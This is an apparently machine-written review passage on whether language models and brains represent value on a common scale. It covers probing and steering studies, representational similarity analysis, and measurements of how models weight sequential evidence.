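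Mentioning a subject is not enough to raise the probe's score, since "You hate cheese" mentions cheese as much as "You adore cheese" does. But a task the model dislikes is also less likely to feature in its answer, so the cheese test cannot show whether the direction represents value or marks what the answer will be about. Researchers could test this by asking the model to name the task it would rather avoid. Steering towards a task should then make the model name it less often if the direction represents value, and more often if it marks what the answer will be about.

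## Whether one internal scale serves many kinds of value

Gilg and colleagues had their models choose between tasks. People also choose between things that have little in common, such as a meal and a concert, or more pay and a shorter commute. Neuroscientists hypothesize that the brain compares such options on a single scale of value, and several groups have looked for a similar scale in language models. Value here means preference, except where noted.

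### The common-currency hypothesis

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain converts the values of food, money, comfort and other goods into amounts on a single scale and compares them. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued for it in a 2012 review of brain-imaging studies. *The case for value as a common currency* (Sripada, 2026) defines such a currency as one continuous dimension on which each option's position represents how good or bad it is overall and influences the choice. The dimension has to represent magnitudes because a chooser with only a ranking could know that safety matters more than money, but not how much money would make up for a small risk.

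One argument for a common scale is that it leaves an animal less to store and update. An animal that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of 20 goods would need 190 rates and would have to revise 19 of them whenever the value of one good changed. With a common scale, it would need 20 values and would revise one.

There is also a good deal of evidence from brain imaging, including 206 studies of subjective value pooled in *The valuation system* (2013). Sripada reports that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of goods as different as food, attractive faces and money, and predicts the rates at which people trade one for another. But a region could respond to both food and money without representing their values on one scale. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes a stricter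 test, in which researchers use activity patterns to predict value across categories of goods. Activity patterns passed this test in two studies, but both used only rewards, so the patterns might reflect salience (how much an option matters) rather than value. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test losses as well as gains, because large wins and large losses are both highly salient but lie at opposite ends of the value scale.

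Some psychologists reject the hypothesis that one internal scale serves many kinds of value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of a university choosing between two candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. They argue that no higher scale of "academic quality" exists on which 22 points of citation score could outweigh 3 points of teaching. They propose that people pick a standard to suit the occasion and compare ranks, which would explain why preferences often shift with context. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* takes a position in between. A taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produce activity over the same range in the human orbitofrontal cortex, but the brain must also keep track of which reward is which so that it can act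 to get the right one.

Sripada points out that a system can use a common currency while it learns but not when it chooses. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a single reward signal makes each action more or less likely, and the trained system needs only the resulting probabilities to choose. The decision network of Song and colleagues worked this way. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement also reduce the quality of each answer to one number, but the trained model may not put its options on one scale.

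Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly think the currency of intuitive decisions is affective valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling. Valence is therefore an obvious thing to look for in a language model, but one would expect to find it anyway, because a model has to distinguish good from bad to predict what people will write.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

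In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) studied eight models: five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 72 billion weights, and one each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They did most of their analysis on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They gave it 175 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and had it either choose between support and opposition or give a rating from 0 to 9.

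The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They applied principal component analysis to 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. In layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. The choice and rating formats gave similar first components (correlation 0.76).

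Lu and colleagues found that steering along this direction also changed the model's judgements on matters unrelated to political opinions, such as whether news headlines were positive or negative. Steering also shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". They then had the model judge 100 statements about the order of letters in the alphabet, and found the main direction in its hidden states for that task. The statements' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995. They named the original direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model treats as true.

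The correlation of 0.995 does not show that the two axes point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that all true statements produce the hidden state (1, 0) and all false ones (−1, 0). The statements' positions are then 1 and −1 on the truth axis, (1, 0), and 0.1 and −0.1 on an axis along (0.1, 0.995). The two sets of positions correlate perfectly, although the axes are nearly at right angles. When the stimuli fall into two groups, almost any axis that separates the groups will give a high correlation.

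The steering experiments are better evidence. In one, the model had to explain its reasoning before judging whether a statement about alphabetical order was right. When steered towards the wrong answer, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". When it was asked whether toads are frogs, its answer emphasised their differences under steering towards "no" and their shared classification under steering towards "yes". Stronger steering away from the truth made such consistent but false arguments more common in all eight models. When the 14-billion-weight model discussed controversial claims, 67 per cent of its arguments were still sound at the strongest steering towards opposition, compared with 37 per cent at the strongest steering towards support.

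The axis evidently influences what the model says, but it may represent agreement rather than value. Lu and colleagues recorded it just before the answer, when the model was about to endorse or reject something. "Support", "right" and "positive" are all ways of saying yes. In terms of the juice experiments, the axis is closer to the choice than to the value of an offer. In smaller models it matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth, and Lu and colleagues describe it as a signal for assent. They expect it to have little influence on a sum such as 3 + 8, where there is nothing to accept or reject. To count as a currency, the axis would also have to reflect how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, which judgments of single statements do not reveal.

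### Emotion concepts and preferred activities

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closer to measuring preferences in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

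The team then had the model choose between 64 activities, presenting every pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating from chess in which a 400-point lead usually corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion vectors at the words describing the activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

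To test for a causal role, Sofroniew and colleagues steered with emotion vectors at the words for half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, enough for an activity previously level with its rival to win about 77 per cent of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered them by 303 points, which would reduce that activity's win rate to about 15 per cent. Across the 35 emotions tested, the effect of steering closely followed each emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The steering vectors were half as long as the average hidden state, whereas Gilg and colleagues had needed at most 6 per cent of that length to control Gemma's choices.

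A single dimension of good and bad, or valence, could account for much of this pattern. The main component of the 171 vectors explained 26 per cent of their variance and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, and suggest that a simple text-embedding model might have a similar structure. Steering with the main component alone, and then with what remains of each vector after removing it, would show whether valence accounts for most of the pattern.

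The vectors also follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or a character in a story, so it is unclear whose feelings they describe. The researchers found no evidence in the model's activations that the Assistant has a lasting emotional state. A high "blissful" reading for an activity could therefore mean that people generally enjoy it, and the model may simply choose what people would enjoy. The vectors respond to more than individual words, however. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller than when the dose was 1,000 mg, even though the user claimed to feel great.

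### Points against pain

A common currency should allow a chooser to give up some of one good to get more of another. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied such a trade-off in Gemma-2-9B-it, using a game from a 2024 study by Geoff Keeling and colleagues. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and has to maximise its points. In some versions, the prompt states that choosing 3 will also cause the model pain, and in others that choosing 2 will give it pleasure. The intensity is given as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" upward.

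According to Bianco and Shiller, Keeling and colleagues had found that several models gave up more points as the stated intensity rose. Gemma did not do this. It made nearly the same choice at every intensity:

| Condition | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98% | 1% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 98% | 1% |
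| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0% | 99% |

The model gave up a point to avoid even "extremely mild" pain, so we can't tell from its choices how much pain a point is worth. The pleasure results are even harder to reconcile with a common scale. The model gave up a point for a pleasure of 1 out of 10 but not for an "exhilarating" one, which should have been worth more if the model had converted both descriptions into amounts on one scale.

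Linear probes could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers onward, as expected, since the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure". A simple count of words and word pairs achieved an AUC of 0.74. At the last token, a probe explained up to 80 per cent of the variation in the numerical intensity of pain and 83 per cent for pleasure. However, Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they had used for training, and each prompt stated the intensity as a number. The probes may therefore have decoded the number itself rather than a representation of how bad a pain of that intensity would be.

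The researchers steered the model using its average hidden state for pleasure minus its average hidden state for pain. Before steering, the model's score for "2" was 1.25 higher than its score for "3", which is a 78 per cent chance of choosing 2 if we ignore all other tokens. Steering the output of the attention block in layer 14 had the largest effect, raising the chance to 96 per cent in one direction and lowering it to 28 per cent in the other. Steering the residual stream after layer 15 had a smaller effect, with chances of 90 and 42 per cent.

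Only very large pushes had these effects. In layer 13 the effect was reversed, and adding "pleasure" made the model more likely to choose 3. Removing the direction after layer 15 barely changed the gap, from 1.25 to 1.125. Bianco and Shiller conclude that many components contribute to the choice. But this direction may instead matter little for the choice, and any sufficiently large push may disturb it. Steering with random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers studied only the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, so the choice may also depend on valence in later ones.

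### Risk, delay and generosity

Other researchers have looked for directions that represent particular tastes. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose repeatedly between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The model kept the gamble it chose, and a random new one replaced the other. If it switches from gamble z to gamble z′ with probability

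π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

then, over many rounds, it will hold each gamble in proportion to π, which measures how strongly it prefers that gamble. The logarithm of π is the utility in the logistic choice model of the previous section.

After 3,000 choices, the researchers estimated this preference for every gamble. They then asked the model how attractive each gamble was and used a regression to predict the estimated preference from the model's hidden states. They used the regression weights to get a steering direction. Steering along it made the model choose the risky option more or less often in classic problems, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. A direction built from words about risk and safety barely changed the model's choices, so its concept of risk, as it appears in vocabulary, did not govern its willingness to take risks.

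The direction may not be specific to risk. The regression predicted how strongly the model preferred each gamble, which can depend on the average payoff as well as the risk. Zhu and colleagues may therefore have found a general signal for the value of gambles, mixed with an attitude to risk. Steering worked best at layer 39 for choices between gambles, but at layer 8 when the model rated the danger of real-life actions such as cheating in an exam.

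Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, used prompts that led several models to avoid or seek risk, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. Steering along the probe's direction towards risk made the models bolder and also more patient, as measured by a lower discount rate (the rate at which they marked down future money). In people, by contrast, those who avoid risk tend to be more patient. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money, and the effect varied between models.

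*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) examined generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. Llama 3.1 8B played 1,000 rounds as a man or woman of a given age. In the 571 rounds in which it calculated the outcome correctly, it gave half the money 65 per cent of the time and otherwise gave nothing. Ma computed a direction for each feature of the prompt, such as the player's gender, and one for the decision to give. Ma then steered the model with the part of the gender direction that lay along the decision direction, to change the influence of gender on giving.

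This method cannot target gender. If the decision direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.2, 0.9), the method keeps only (0.2, 0), which points towards giving. Age or any other feature would leave a vector along the same line. The results are consistent with this problem. Ma tried 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, and in 17 per cent of them female players were significantly more or less likely to give than male players. In nearly all of these, female players gave more often, whichever way Ma had steered, and the size of the difference was almost unrelated to the strength of steering. Female players had also given slightly more often without steering, though not significantly. If that small difference is real, it would reach significance by chance in about one experiment in five.

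Finding separate directions for risk, patience and generosity would not count against a common currency, because these preferences determine how much an option is worth, and only the resulting values have to be on one scale. In the small networks of Battista and colleagues, the input weights encoded the preferences, and the connections between units carried out the comparison.

### How to tell a currency from a good-bad feature

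These findings could mean that a language model puts its options on a shared scale and chooses the one with the higher value, or that it has a general feature for good and bad, learned from text, that correlates with many judgements and influences some of them. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that researchers had found robust directions for positive and negative sentiment in language models by 2023. A general good-bad feature would also explain why Gilg and colleagues' preference probe separated true statements from false ones, since people tend to write about truth approvingly.

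Steering alone cannot show whether a model uses a common scale. If the model tends to choose whatever its training texts describe as good, making an option seem better will make the model choose it more often, with or without such a scale. A common scale and a general good-bad feature do, however, lead to different predictions about amounts. To test these, researchers could first measure how the model trades money against waiting time, including losses and delays as well as gains, so that they don't mistake salience for value. They could then train a probe on choices about money alone and apply it to descriptions of waiting times. If the model uses a common scale, the probe should give the same reading for a sum of money and a saving of time whenever the model is indifferent between them. A good-bad feature might rank the sums and the times correctly, but there is no reason to expect it to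 match them at the rate at which the model trades one for the other. The match should also hold when the wording changes, for example when the option that the model prefers is described gloomily.

Steering could then provide a stricter check. Suppose an extra $10 raises the reading by 0.2 and waiting one hour less raises it by 0.1. If the scale is shared, steering an option's reading up by 0.2 should make up for either $10 less or two more hours of waiting. If it makes up for the $10 but for only ten more minutes of waiting, the direction affects both kinds of choice but is not the scale on which the model compares money and waiting time.

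## Comparing representations by their pattern of similarities

A model that compares different goods on one scale should respond in similar ways to offers of equal worth, even when the goods have little else in common. Probes and steering test for this along a single direction in the hidden state. Representational similarity analysis instead uses the whole pattern of activity. It does not require the units of the two systems to match, so it can compare a language model with a monkey's brain even though no unit in the model corresponds to a particular neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models to one another.

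### Four offers and two predictions

The researcher records the system's response to each condition as a list of numbers, one for each unit, and then computes how much the responses differ for every pair of conditions, for example as the distance between the two lists. These differences form the representational dissimilarity matrix, which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The researcher then writes down the matrix that a hypothesis predicts and correlates the two matrices across all pairs. Some studies use similarities instead of dissimilarities, which only reverses the sign.

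Take again a chooser for whom one unit of juice A is worth two of juice B, and consider the offers 1A, 2A, 2B and 4B. Counted in units of B, their values are 2, 4, 2 and 4. A value code predicts that 1A and 2B look alike. An identity code, which registers only the kind of juice, predicts that 1A and 2A look alike. Suppose that the network has two units. The activity of one equals the value of the offer, and the activity of the other is 1 for juice A and 0 for juice B. The response to 1A is then (2, 1) and the response to 4B is (4, 0), so the distance between them is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. The six pairs give:

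| Pair of offers | Value code predicts | Identity code predicts | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 2A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1A and 2B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1A and 4B | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2A and 2B | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2A and 4B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2B and 4B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The measured distances correlate at 0.98 with the value prediction and at −0.34 with the identity prediction. The network's second unit distinguishes the juices perfectly, but a researcher who saw only these correlations might conclude that the network ignores the kind of juice. The identity prediction does badly because the differences in value are twice as large as those in identity, and because the two predictions correlate at −0.5. Fitting both predictions at once avoids the mistake, since the squared distances are exactly four times the value prediction plus the identity prediction.

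A poor match with the value matrix is therefore weak evidence against a common scale. A model could compare all goods along one direction in its activation space while thousands of other directions encoded what kind of good each one was. The model's similarity matrix would then mostly reflect the kind of good rather than its value.

To judge whether a correlation could have arisen by chance, researchers shuffle the condition labels many times and recompute it each time. Four offers are too few for this test because the 24 ways to relabel them produce only three different value matrices, so a perfect match would come up by chance one time in three. For brain recordings, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) also showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from noisy scans puts spurious structure into the matrix computed from those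 patterns.

### What examples in the prompt change

For a language model, each condition can be a prompt. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) used the method in *Decoding In-Context Learning* to find out what changes inside a model when its prompt contains examples. They studied Llama-2, with 70 billion weights, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. Each of 256 prompts listed some points on a straight line, and the model had to find the missing coordinate of another point. Two points determine a line, so any further points, up to six, served as examples.

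The researchers represented each prompt as a list of numbers, taking the largest value that each coordinate of the hidden state reached over all the tokens. They put the coordinates on a common scale so that a few extreme ones would not dominate, then measured the similarity of every pair of prompts by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The 256 prompts gave 32,640 pairs. The hypothesis matrix had a 1 for each pair whose lines had the same slope and a 0 for all others.

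As the number of examples rose, both models made smaller errors and their similarity matrices correlated more strongly with the hypothesis. The correlation increased in all the layers tested except the first. A probe trained to identify which of eight slopes a prompt described also improved with more examples, and its accuracy was higher when the models' errors were smaller.

Overlap in the text could explain part of this. If each of the 16 lines appeared in 16 prompts and each slope belonged to two lines, each prompt shared its slope with 31 others, 15 of which described the same line. Prompts about the same line contain similar numbers, and extra points add to the overlap, so the match with the hypothesis could improve even if the models never computed a slope. The first layer is closest to the text, so the lack of improvement there is some evidence against this explanation.

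In a second task, the models read that one person was reading a book, another was swimming and a third was doing the same as the first, along with some distracting details. They then had to say what the third person was doing. Yousefi and colleagues built three hypothesis matrices for comparing pairs of prompts. One marked pairs with the same activity in the answer, another marked pairs about the same person, and the third combined the two, with 1 for a match on both, 0.5 for a match on one and 0 for neither. Adding one solved example to the prompt made both models more accurate. It also improved the match with all three matrices in Vicuna, and with the activity and combined matrices in Llama. When the researchers examined five layers of Llama separately, the improvement for the combined matrix was significant only in layer 60. They did not intervene on the hidden states, so they established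 only a correlation between better representations and better answers.

Neither task involves value, but the design would suit the slot machines of Hayes and colleagues, which came in fixed pairs. If a model represents absolute value, its hidden states should be similar for the $24 and $27 machines. If it represents relative value, they should be similar for the $18 and $36 machines, since each is the better machine in its pair. Adding comparisons to the prompt should then shift the similarities from the first pattern to the second.

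### Learning values and learning actions

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) applied the method to value in the sense of expected reward. They compared two standard ways of learning from reward, DQN and PPO. DQN learns a Q value for every action and takes the action with the highest one. PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. It also learns to predict future reward, but uses the predictions only to make training steadier. The researchers gave both learners nearly identical networks and trained them on an overhead view of a maze copied from one built for mice. Reaching the goal took six two-way choices.

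Two positions in a maze can be equivalent because they have the same value or because they share the same best move. Consider a square of four cells with the goal at the top right. The top-left and bottom-right cells are mirror images, each one step from the goal, so they have the same value, but the best move is right from the top-left cell and up from the bottom-right cell. Two positions can also share the same best move even if one is much further from the goal. These two kinds of equivalence correspond to value and choice in the juice experiments.

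After training, DQN's network responded similarly to positions that were equivalent in the first sense, but showed little similarity between positions that shared only a best move. PPO's network showed the reverse, though both solved the maze. DQN's estimates of value were more accurate than PPO's, even though PPO had an output trained to predict reward.

The two kinds of equivalence overlap, so Halvagal and colleagues counted the pairs. Only 2.4 per cent of all pairs of positions were equivalent in value under the maze's symmetries, while 30 per cent shared the best move. Because 62 per cent of the value-equivalent pairs also shared the best move, a pure value code would produce some similarity between same-move positions. But only 5 per cent of the same-move pairs were value-equivalent, so PPO's grouping by move can't be a by-product of a value code.

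DQN also learns by replaying stored experience, while PPO learns only from what its current behaviour produces. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third learner, SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from its current behaviour, as PPO does. In a smaller maze, SARSA's network grouped positions by value, as DQN's did, so the learning objective seems to matter more than the source of the experience.

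This result limits what one can infer from successful choice. A network that chooses well may organise its activity around actions and represent value only weakly, as one would expect of Song and colleagues' decision network. But Battista and colleagues' networks, which also had outputs for both action and expected reward, organised their activity mainly by chosen value. The balance evidently depends on the task, the details of training and the type of learner.

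The contrast was less clear in two other tasks. In one, the task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Each network responded similarly to states that called for the same push, but only DQN's also responded more similarly to mirror images. In the video game Pong, DQN's responses to mirrored screens were only slightly more alike than its responses to random pairs of screens, and PPO's network grouped screens by action only in its last layers.

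Halvagal and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, text descriptions of a small maze in six formats, from shuffled lists of connections to a tree drawn with text characters. They recorded its hidden states for different starting points. In every format, the hidden states were more alike for starting points with the same best move. Value-equivalent points lie at the same depth in the maze, so the researchers used all points at the same depth as a baseline. Hidden states for value-equivalent points were more alike than this baseline when the prompt contained the drawn tree and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the connections in order. The model thus represented the symmetry between these points mainly when the prompt made it easy to see. The grouping by best move may reflect the answer the model was about to give, a problem that also affects the recordings of Hayes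 and colleagues.

### Comparing decisions case by case

A dissimilarity matrix counts every difference in activity, whether or not it matters for the decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare two systems using only the activity relevant to a given classification. Suppose three systems classify photographs as dogs or cats, and each system's relevant activity is reduced to one number per photograph, with a positive number meaning "dog". For four photographs of dogs, the first system gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the third gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three classify these photographs correctly, but the ones that are easiest for the first two systems (correlation 1) are hardest for the third (correlation −1 with each of the others).

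The researchers first reduce the activity of a brain area or network layer to 25 principal components. They then find the axis that best separates two classes and use each image's position on that axis as its decision variable. They correlate the two systems' decision variables within each class and average over all classes and pairs of classes. Noise lowers correlations, so they also split each system's units into two halves and divide the correlation between systems by the agreement between halves. If the halves of each system correlate at 0.8 and the two systems correlate at 0.4, the corrected figure is 0.5.

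The method is less sensitive to shared bias than comparing the choices themselves. When Qian and colleagues gave two simulated observers the same bias towards one answer, a standard measure of agreement between their choices changed with the bias, but the decision variable correlation did not.

They applied it to recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, such as faces, cars and fruits. The data came from 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two areas of the visual system. The researchers compared the monkeys with each other and with image classifiers:

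| Systems compared | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 models trained to resist deliberately misleading images | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 models trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard models, those that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were less like the monkeys in how they told objects apart (r = −0.70).

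The monkeys only looked at the images and made no choices. Their decision variable is therefore what an ideal linear reader could extract from the recorded neurons, which may differ from the quantity that would drive a monkey's choice. The figure of 0.57 also comes from only one pair of animals. For value, a better experiment would record from monkeys while they choose between juices and give a network the same offers. Researchers could then look at the offers for which the monkeys and the network both choose juice A, and test whether they favour it most strongly in the same cases.

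### The same function with different matrices

Two networks can compute the same function and still have different matrices. In the juice example, multiplying the second unit's activity by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves every output unchanged. But the correlations with the two predictions swap, becoming −0.34 for value and 0.98 for identity.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear step. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and W₁x is its hidden response. For any invertible matrix Q,

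W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

so the hidden response can become QW₁x without any effect on the output. If Q only rotates the responses, all distances between them stay the same. If it stretches some directions more than others, as in the juice example, the distances change. Braun and colleagues showed how extreme this can get with a network that had learned a small hierarchy of items. They chose weights that arranged its hidden responses in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the correct outputs.

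They then trained a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its weights until its responses to 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, yet it still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden responses but use them for different purposes if their later weights differ.

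These examples were constructed, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce an elephant. The same analysis identifies conditions under which the matrix does reflect the task. All solutions that keep both the hidden responses and the outgoing weights as small as possible share one matrix, which is determined by the training data. These solutions are also the least affected by random disturbances to the weights. Solutions that are robust to noisy inputs or perform well on new data can still have different matrices. Brains have to cope with fluctuating connections, and developers often train networks from small initial weights or penalise large ones. Both brains and artificial networks may therefore tend towards solutions that reflect the task, but researchers have to check this for each network they study.

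### Simple features can crowd out complex ones

Ordinary training also introduces distortion. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits: an easy one, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both outputs read from the same layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over half of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent, according to a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

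The imbalance also affects similarity analysis. Networks trained on two hard features looked more like networks that computed only easy features than like other networks trained on the same two hard features. A network that computed one easy and one hard feature looked much like one that computed only the easy feature.

One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is 1" with one unit for "X or Y" and another for "X and Y", or with one unit for "X without Y" and another for "Y without X". With the first pair of units, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical responses, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce different ones. With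 the second pair, the reverse is true. The two solutions therefore have different matrices even though they give the same answers.

A feature's small share of the variance is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. When Lampinen and colleagues steered along a feature's direction, they could reverse the network's report of that feature for every input without affecting the other feature. They had to steer less for the hard feature than for the easy one.

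In a choice between risky offers, value is a harder feature to compute than the kind of good, because it depends on the product of quantity and probability, while the kind of good is often plain from the input. A network could rely on value for every choice and still have a matrix that mostly reflects the kind of good. Decision variable correlation is less affected by this problem because it uses only what separates the classes. However, its first step keeps the components with the most variance and could discard a weak signal. Qian and colleagues report that their results are robust to the details of this step.

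Researchers can't simply correct for a preference for easy features, because its size and direction vary. In one experiment, networks learned to name the colour, texture and shape of objects in images. Plain image networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, as expected, but ResNets, another common design, represented shape most strongly.

If brains have the same bias, it may also affect comparisons between them. Researchers often treat the match between the representations of two people or animals as the best that a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two individuals may compute the same complex feature in incompatible ways. A model could then reach this supposed limit by matching only the simple features that both share.

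### When the matrices are informative

Similarity analysis is more reliable when the compared matrices come from one network with fixed weights. In the study by Yousefi and colleagues, the examples in the prompt could not rescale a unit or swap one solution for another, so any change in the matrix had to come from the different text and how the model processed it. Comparing different networks is riskier, but a controlled contrast helps. Halvagal and colleagues kept the architecture and task the same, started from a prediction about the learning objective, and tested that prediction on a third learner.

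A match is also more informative than a mismatch. If a network's responses group offers by value, and the wording, the quantities and the kinds of good can't explain the grouping, the network must distinguish offers by their value or by something closely tied to it. If the responses don't group offers by value, the network may still represent value in a direction along which its responses vary little. Lampinen and colleagues note that interventions alone don't solve this problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven methods. They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for every feature that contributes to it. For a network that chooses between juices, this would mean first measuring how its choices depend on quantity, probability and kind of juice, then fitting a matrix for each of these alongside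 the one for value.

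## How evidence is weighed and when a choice is settled

In most of the experiments so far, the chooser had all the options before it had to decide. But many decisions depend on evidence that arrives piece by piece. Neuroscientists study how much each piece of evidence counts towards such a choice, and when the choice is settled. Both questions also apply to language models, which read a prompt in order and may then write hundreds of words before they act. The studies in this section measure either the decision variable, which here means how strongly a system favours one answer over another, or the choice itself. None of them measures what an option is worth.

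### Adding up evidence

According to a widely used account of perceptual decisions, the brain accumulates evidence. A monkey judging which way a cloud of dots is moving gets only weak, noisy evidence at each moment. Its brain keeps a running total, which rises with evidence of rightward motion and falls with evidence of leftward motion. The sign of the total determines the choice. If the monkey can answer at any time, it does so once the total reaches a bound. The line attractor in the network of Mante and colleagues can hold such a total.

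A simple version of the account is

dz/dt = −z/τ + w(t)e(t)

where z is the running total and e(t) is the evidence at time t, positive for one answer and negative for the other. The weight w(t) sets how much of that evidence enters the total, and τ sets how slowly the total leaks away. A perfect memory has an infinite τ, so that nothing leaks.

Experimenters who study only behaviour cannot observe z, but they can estimate how strongly the evidence at each position sways the final choice. They fit a regression over many trials:

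y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

Here y is the final preference for answer A over answer B, and x₁ to x_T are the pieces of evidence, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B. The fitted weights, plotted against position, form the integration kernel. Suppose the evidence is A, A, A, B, B. With equal weights of 0.2, the weighted sum is +0.2 and the answer is A. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is −0.4 and the answer is B, although A appeared more often.

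The best shape for a kernel depends on the task. Counting requires weighting all the evidence equally. When the world keeps changing, recent evidence should count for more because old evidence goes out of date. A chooser that stops at a bound ignores later evidence, so its kernel is higher at the start.

### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, measured integration kernels in seven language models, which use between 2 and 12 billion weights for each token. The prompt named two target letters, and each turn of the conversation then showed one letter. After the last letter, the model had to name the target that had appeared more often. The researchers fixed its reply at every earlier turn to "WAIT", so it always received the whole sequence. Sequences had 20 to 60 letters, and the standard condition used 40, with 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Each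 model answered the same conversation twice, once directly and once after written reasoning.

The direct answers gave the most weight to the last few letters, a little extra to the first, and very little to those in between. This recency effect appeared at every sequence length and level of difficulty. When scored by the probability they gave to the correct letter, the direct answers did about as well as guessing on average. They did worse on longer sequences, even though the difference between the two letter counts was larger. This measure penalises confident errors heavily, so the poor scores may partly reflect overconfidence. For example, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 90 per cent scores worse than one that always gives each letter a probability of 50 per cent.

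Written reasoning improved the answers and made the weights nearly equal. The answers with and without reasoning followed the same conversation, so the change must have come from what the model did after the last letter. The amount of reasoning rose sharply with the number of letters but depended much less on how close the counts were.

Practice did not improve the models' direct answers. Over ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, with feedback after each game on whether the answer was right, the models became more confident but gave less probability to the correct letter. They also put more weight on the last letter. Xue and colleagues contrast this with people and animals, which they say add up evidence without effort. But they ran no human experiment, and earlier work by some of the same researchers reported that people also weight evidence unevenly. The study tested only fairly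 small models, so the largest current ones might do better.

### Why a kernel does not reveal an accumulator

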